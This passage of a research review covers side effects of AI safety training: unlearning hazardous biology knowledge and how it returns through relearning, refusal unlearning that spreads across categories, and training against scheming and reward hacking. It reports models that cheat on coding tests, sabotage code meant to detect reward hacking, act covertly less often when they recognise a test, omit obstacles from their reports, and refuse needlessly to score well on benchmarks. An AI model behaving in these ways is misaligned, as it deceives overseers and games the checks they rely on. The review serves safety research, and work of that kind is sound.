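Scores fell most in jurisprudence, as one would expect from its overlap with law. In mathematics, the model started less than 10 points above chance and lost more than half of that margin, though Li and colleagues call the change small.

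Initial checks found little sign of hidden knowledge, as simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations did barely better than chance at picking the right answers. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an altered model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance recovered. A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score could be recovered without retraining. All three outcomes therefore seem to have occurred in Zephyr-7B: some knowledge was hidden, some was harder to recover and may have been gone, and introductory virology was damaged.

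### Loss by distance from the topic

Virology and college biology are only two points on a scale of closeness to the hazardous material, and Rinberg and colleagues tested knowledge across the whole scale. They ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity to each of 584 topics in WMDP-Bio, and had a language model write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles. They then used the questions to test copies of Llama-3-8B altered by eight unlearning methods.

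All eight unlearned copies of the model lost the most accuracy on topics close to the target. Nearly all did better as topics became less related, but at different rates. Accuracy rose smoothly with the ELM method, while with TAR and gradient difference it stayed well below normal even on distant topics. The losses had appeared minimal when the same copies were evaluated with MMLU.

Scores fell much less on questions about the closest topics than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. The gap may be partly due to the generated questions being easier. People who were given some of them without the relevant facts still answered 46–48% correctly, so a model could lose a concept and still score fairly well.

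Rinberg and colleagues also found that a method's pattern of losses hardly changed from one model to another, and they concluded that the pattern is a property of the method. The evidence for this comes mostly from ELM, the only method they tested on all four model families.

Other recent work also suggests that the damage depends on the unlearning method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a technique after which Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B scored lower on hazardous questions than they did after RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU. Its MMLU tests focus on subjects close to the hazardous ones, where RMU had done the most damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measures losses on the forget set separately from losses on closely related passages, and tries to predict the damage before a developer unlearns anything.

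### How easily the knowledge returns

Relearning can happen by accident. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where the forget and retain topics overlap, reports that models regained unlearned biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text. That text did not contain the answers, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures largely to syntax, so harmless text on any topic may revive forgotten content if its sentences have a similar structure.

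Some methods resist relearning better than others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an altered model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. An earlier method designed to prevent relearning did much worse in a related test, where the model's score on the forgotten material rose to 58%.

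Resistance to relearning need not reduce general ability either. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) added a new component to an existing method, then compared models that had forgotten equally much and predicted ordinary text about equally well. The models with the new component regained less knowledge on both datasets tested.

### When the unlearned behaviour is refusal

Unlearning can also remove a behaviour, which can have larger side effects. In earlier work, training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the effects of unlearning could spread in a similar way. They collected a model's own refusals on one subject and used negative preference optimisation to make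 those refusals less likely. They did this in Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, for cybersecurity and for a category they call safety.

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly narrow effects. In Mistral, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% for cybersecurity requests and from 94% to 64% for safety requests. It fell by no more than about 6 points in any other category.

Unlearning safety refusals affected almost everything. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate before unlearning, after unlearning, and after unlearning with added retain data.

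| Requests | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94%, 37%, 41% | 98%, 18%, 16% |
| Cybersecurity | 67%, 10%, 70% | 93%, 13%, 55% |
| Bias | 97%, 40%, 57% | 100%, 62%, 70% |
| Toxicity | 100%, 97%, 94% | 100%, 71%, 83% |
| Medical and legal | 46%, 17%, 26% | 42%, 33%, 38% |
| Privacy | 28%, 10%, 18% | 32%, 25%, 25% |
| Harmless | 42%, 35%, 38% | 52%, 11%, 18% |

MMLU scores fell by about one point or less, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed all of this.

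"Misalignment" may be too strong a word for these results. Mushtaq and colleagues measured how often the models refused, not whether their answers were malicious, and a model that answers a question about religion has not necessarily given a biased answer. Refusals of harmless requests fell too, by 41 points in Qwen. The models seem to have become less likely to refuse requests in general, which would follow if the categories share internal representations of refusal. In Mistral, the safety direction did overlap with all the other categories, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety.

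The retain data consisted of refusals from the other categories and some harmless examples. Adding it fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only about 30% of the lost refusals on bias. Mushtaq and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers, again with retain data added. In Mistral, this cut safety refusals further, to 28%, and left refusals on bias almost unchanged at 96%. Most of the spread was therefore avoidable in that model, though it lost some general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling by three points.

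### Never teaching the material

A developer can instead remove the hazardous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect biology words, which was 8–9% of documents. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained for the same length of time.

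The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and the MMLU subjects outside biology. On the hazardous-biology test, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a relative of RMU, but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

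Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. Circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. A company that controls access to its model could make use of this weakness by supplying the missing documents only to approved researchers.

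Filters also make mistakes. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This preserved useful abilities but reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by only 33% relative to chance, so much of the harmful capability seems to have remained.

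### Training knowledge into removable parts

Selective gradient masking tries to cope with text that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
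- Some of the text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also changes mostly these weights, because they already specialise in that subject. Deleting them therefore removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

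Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. As intended, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of general performance. It also lost some general ability, about as much as if 5% of the training computation had been wasted. The model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps for a model treated with RMU.

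One result from the filtered models bears on whether such losses are inevitable. Removing only the biology articles from the training data made the model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment, although all the articles on those subjects stayed in. Interference from a later edit cannot explain the loss, because no unlearning method was applied to this model. Biology articles help a model learn to predict medical ones. The same filter made the model slightly better at history, geography and culture, because it spent more of its training on them.

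These models are tiny by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a successor, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). GRAM puts each dangerous subject in its own module, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out, and its general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data. Larger models showed a wider gap in performance between retained and removed subjects, but they were still better than smaller models at the removed subjects. Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. It has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

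### Whether the loss is inevitable

The filtering experiments are strong evidence against the claim that removing knowledge must damage unrelated abilities. The tests covered language, common sense and 53 academic subjects, so if removing knowledge of dangerous biology caused equal harm elsewhere, that harm would have to lie entirely outside those areas. However, the tests used 6.9-billion-weight models and could have missed a small loss, and they did not cover behaviours such as honesty or flattery.

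Some loss of knowledge close to the unlearned topic does seem inevitable, because knowledge of one subject supports another. But the loss in medicine need not equal the reduction in danger. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* offers a standard for judging unlearning, defining success as behaving like a model retrained without the forgotten data. By that definition, whatever a model trained on filtered data loses in medicine is a result of not knowing biology, and any further loss after unlearning is due to the method. Nobody has a filtered copy of Zephyr-7B, so we cannot tell how much of its 26-point fall in virology was avoidable. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one.

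How much is lost also depends on when a developer intervenes. Unlearning takes little compute and can be applied after a problem is discovered, but it has usually left more knowledge recoverable than filtering the training data has. Filtering requires the developer to anticipate the danger, label the text and train a new model. Most experiments compare filtering with one or two unlearning methods, though, and the more durable methods of 2025 and 2026 might narrow the gap. Filtering also suits some targets better than others. Instructions for growing a pathogen appear in a limited set of documents, but flattery and deception appear throughout human writing, and a model that had never read about deception might be worse at recognising it.

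## When a suppressed behaviour returns in another form

A model that stops misbehaving in one way may start misbehaving in another way that serves the same purpose. To establish that this has happened, researchers need to show that the first behaviour became less common, that another behaviour serving the same purpose became more common, and that the suppression caused the increase.

Suppose a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it sometimes deletes the tests it can't pass. The developer penalises deletion, and the model starts writing programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. This may be substitution, because both tricks earn the reward for a task the model has not solved. If the model became ruder instead, that would be an ordinary side effect.

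A behaviour's function is the aim it serves. Researchers can test a claim about function by removing the supposed benefit. For example, if a model uses two tricks because passing the tests earns reward, both should become rarer when it is trained further without that reward.

### Self-repair inside a model

In self-repair, other parts of a model make up for a removed part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), an early paper on self-repair, illustrates it with two components. The first passes on a signal u. The second adds nothing while the first is working but supplies u if the first is switched off, so the output is u either way. Repair can also be partial. If one component adds 6 to a word's score, and a later one adds 4 only when the first is missing, removing the first lowers the score by 2 instead of 6.

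Layers also counteract one another in unmodified models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added. The overlap between the two layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, compared with almost 0 for unrelated directions. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and sometimes added part of it back when they removed it.

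The next layer responds differently to a small push Δ depending on its direction. Along certain directions, the layer adds about λΔ, which leaves (1 + λ)Δ. Where the layers corrected each other, λ was often close to −1, so the push almost disappeared, or close to 0.5, so it grew by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the cancellation may be why steering often needs large strengths, but they did not test steering itself.

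In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to probability while the steering was still on. The model restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% of steered answers its last attempt was better than its first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

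A model doesn't have to detect the steering to restart its answer; reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the opening of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched test. Continuations of the steered model's own corrections scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for continuations of ordinary on-topic text of the same length. This difference is harder to explain. The wording of a correction may simply be a stronger cue, or something inside the model may be counteracting the steering.

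All of this steering was towards irrelevant topics, so it's unclear whether models resist steering that suppresses a harmful behaviour. If they did, the suppression would usually fail rather than produce a substitute behaviour, because self-repair brings back the same behaviour by another internal route. The first of the three conditions is therefore not met.

### A penalty that leaves the reward in place

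Training can also cause substitution more directly. Suppose the coding model gets 10 points for passing the tests. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, so it scores 4 points on average. Deleting the tests scores 10, and printing the expected outputs averages 9 because it occasionally fails. If the developer adds a 12-point penalty for deleting the tests, deletion scores −2, but printing the outputs still scores more than twice as much as honest work. Further training will make printing the outputs more likely, whether or not the model does anything like planning. As an earlier section explained, suppression automatically moves some probability to variants, but here the reward keeps reinforcing the variant until the developer stops rewarding it.

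An early, unusually well-controlled demonstration comes from an image study. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. A classifier could therefore do well by using either clue and largely ignoring the car.

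The researchers then tested several correction methods, giving them labels for the background but not for the object. One method, SUBG, discards images until every combination of car and background is equally common. With ordinary training, accuracy was 14.6 points below its usual level when only the background was misleading, and 11.3 points below when only the object was. SUBG eliminated the first gap but widened the second to 36.4 points.

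The next table shows accuracies instead of these gaps and adds two methods. DI, which also uses only the background labels, trains a separate classifier for each kind of background. Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, trains on images in which they swapped the backgrounds and objects. The last column weights the four kinds of image equally.

| | Neither clue misleading | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading | Average |
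|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% | 74.6% |
| SUBG | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| DI | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 94.1% |

Suppressing one behaviour does not always make others worse by the same amount. SUBG barely changed the average, but DI raised it by eight points with the same labels, and Last Layer Ensemble almost eliminated the problem.

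Li and colleagues conclude that correcting one shortcut makes a model rely more on others, but their accuracies don't establish this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise when a classifier loses a clue that happened to support the right answer. Suppose a simple classifier adds up weighted clues, with a weight of 3 for the car, 2 for the background and 4 for the object. If only the object is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the answer is right. Once training makes the classifier ignore the background, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the answer is wrong, even though the object's weight is still 4.

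When both clues are misleading, the total improves from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this kind of classifier, neutralising more clues never makes the worst case worse, although it can hurt particular groups of images. Experiments on bird photographs were consistent with this. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%.

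The car results fit this explanation well. Converting the accuracies in the table into standard deviations, with the z function from the section on refusal training, gives a rough measure of each clue's influence. Changing the object from matching to misleading lowers accuracy by about 1.4 standard deviations with both ordinary training and SUBG. The same change to the background lowers it by about 1.6 with ordinary training and almost 0 with SUBG. So the classifier probably relied on the object no more with SUBG than with ordinary training, and the background had been hiding some of the damage from misleading objects. If that is right, the best-known example of shortcut replacement fails the second condition.

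### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

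After the training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. This awareness conceals nothing and breaks no rule, so it is not a substitute for covert action. But it casts doubt on the first condition, because covert actions may have decreased less outside tests than during them.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 15% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 12% to 3%, even though the model behaves as before in each kind of situation.

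To separate the two explanations, the researchers edited the models' reasoning to either affirm or deny that the situation was a test of alignment, then let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often after edits affirming a test and more often after edits denying one. Awareness of being tested therefore affects the measured rate of covert actions, and the researchers could not rule out that it accounts for part of the improvement. They also found that ordinary training for ability increased this awareness, so it did not come only from the training against covert actions.

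Penalising signs of misconduct in a model's visible reasoning carries a related risk, because the signs can disappear while the misconduct continues.

### Reward hacking that spread less

The coding model's tricks are examples of reward hacking, or earning reward without doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking can make other behaviour worse. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage work on AI safety. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

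The researchers reduced this spread without stopping the cheating by adding a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%, which is the reverse of substitution.

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One explanation is that, without the added line, training rewards the model for doing something it represents as wrong, which strengthens wrongdoing in general. The line makes the same action count as following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the training prompt as tying the bad behaviour to a situation that doesn't arise in ordinary use, which makes the behaviour less likely to appear there.

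*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same benefit. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while those that didn't learn to hack did not. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that never learned to hack. The paper also tested replacing the prompt with training documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debates, but unlike the prompt, the belief did not protect it from the wider misalignment.

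Inoculation may also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss misconduct that returns when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In a comparable case from Anthropic's study, safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. Neither case is substitution unless the remaining misconduct became more common.

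### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (2025) uses a similar idea with activations instead of words. A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. If a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that might make it sycophantic, they can use preventative steering, which *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) explains as adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removing it when training ends. The more obvious remedy is to subtract the vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs.

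Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 2, and answers like those in the training data correspond to a score of 8. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model scores about 8, and the developer must then use steering to subtract 6 in every run, with whatever side effects that has. If the developer instead adds a vector that raises the score by 6 during training, the model already scores 8, so training changes the weights little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the score returns to about 2. Lambert gives essentially this explanation. The example is simplified, because fine-tuning a real model can produce sycophancy in ways that one vector doesn't capture.

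Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both supply the unwanted trait from outside during training, so that the model has less to learn. In Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting barely changed the reward hacking but limited its spread, while preventative steering aims to keep the trait from developing. In *Persona Vectors*, preventative steering preserved general knowledge better than steering the model after training did. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that this earlier work had not checked refusal, which other kinds of steering often weaken.

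### Model comparisons from late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a result that looks like substitution. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The two behaviours could share a function. When a model can't finish a task, getting round a restriction or handing over incomplete work without comment might earn more reward than admitting that it is stuck.

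The comparison can't establish that hypothesis, though it is a reasonable one. Successive releases can differ in their pretraining, data, reinforcement learning and tools. Any of these could have made omissions more common, and the new models might have omitted just as much without training against improper actions. A company that runs dozens of tests should also expect a few scores to fall from one release to the next. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so even if they had replaced improper actions, they were partly avoidable.

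OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Greater ability might explain both changes, without either causing the other.

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare each altered model with the model it came from. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The target models had about 2 to 7 billion weights, and the agents worked on one failure at a time. The best method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

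Working on several tests at once was important. When teams of agents tried to improve a single jailbreak test, their best methods did much better on that test but hardly changed average results on three other refusal tests. On one test, HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for methods that passed. Refusing everything was the easy way to score well, just as printing the expected outputs was for the coding model.

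The single-failure experiments could not detect one failure replacing another, so Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. These searches scored ten kinds of harm together, from misinformation to emotional reliance.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Improved on all ten harms | 116 | 141 |
| Got worse at all on harmful uplift (help with dangerous tasks) | 135 | 51 |
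| Got significantly worse on any harm | 2 | 0 |

Small losses were common, but large ones were rare. The main side effect was over-refusal. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model closed 43% of the gap on harmful uplift, while the best version that passed the over-refusal check closed 9%. This is a tradeoff between safety and usefulness rather than substitution, because needless refusals don't serve the aims that harmful answers served.

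These searches show that some methods reduce ten harms together. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a developer targets only one harm, because the agents knew that all ten counted and could abandon any approach that made another worse. The tests for awareness of being evaluated also relied on what the models wrote, so they could miss awareness that a model did not express.

### An experiment that could establish cause

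To find out whether suppressing improper actions causes models to omit obstacles, researchers could start with a single model and set it workplace tasks that it can't properly complete. They would train several copies in each of three groups:

1. The control group trains on the same tasks for the same time, with no penalty for improper actions.
2. The second group has a penalty for improper actions but is otherwise identical.
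3. The third group has the same penalty, and a clear report of an obstacle earns as much as a finished task.

Before training, the researchers would name omission as the expected substitute and fix how they will measure it. They would then test every copy on new tasks. Suppose the first two groups gave these results:

| What the model does when blocked | Control group | Penalty for improper actions |
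|---|---|---|
| Gets round the block improperly | 19% | 5% |
| Omits the obstacle | 11% | 18% |
| Reports the obstacle | 70% | 77% |

With the penalty, improper actions are 14 percentage points lower and omissions are 7 points higher. If those 14 points had been split between omissions and no misconduct in their original ratio of 11 to 70, omissions would have risen by only 1.9 points. The extra rise suggests that omissions partly replaced improper actions. Total misconduct would still have fallen from 30% to 23%.

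The third group tests that interpretation. If models omit obstacles because work that looks finished earns more reward, omissions should fall when an honest report earns just as much. If omissions stay at 18%, the penalty may have increased them in some other way, perhaps by making reports shorter.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 18%, the researchers would need roughly 400 test tasks per group, and more if results vary much between identically trained copies. They would also need to repeat some tests with the models' reasoning edited to affirm or deny that the task is a test, as OpenAI and Apollo did. Otherwise, a fall in improper actions might mean only that the models had become better at recognising tests.
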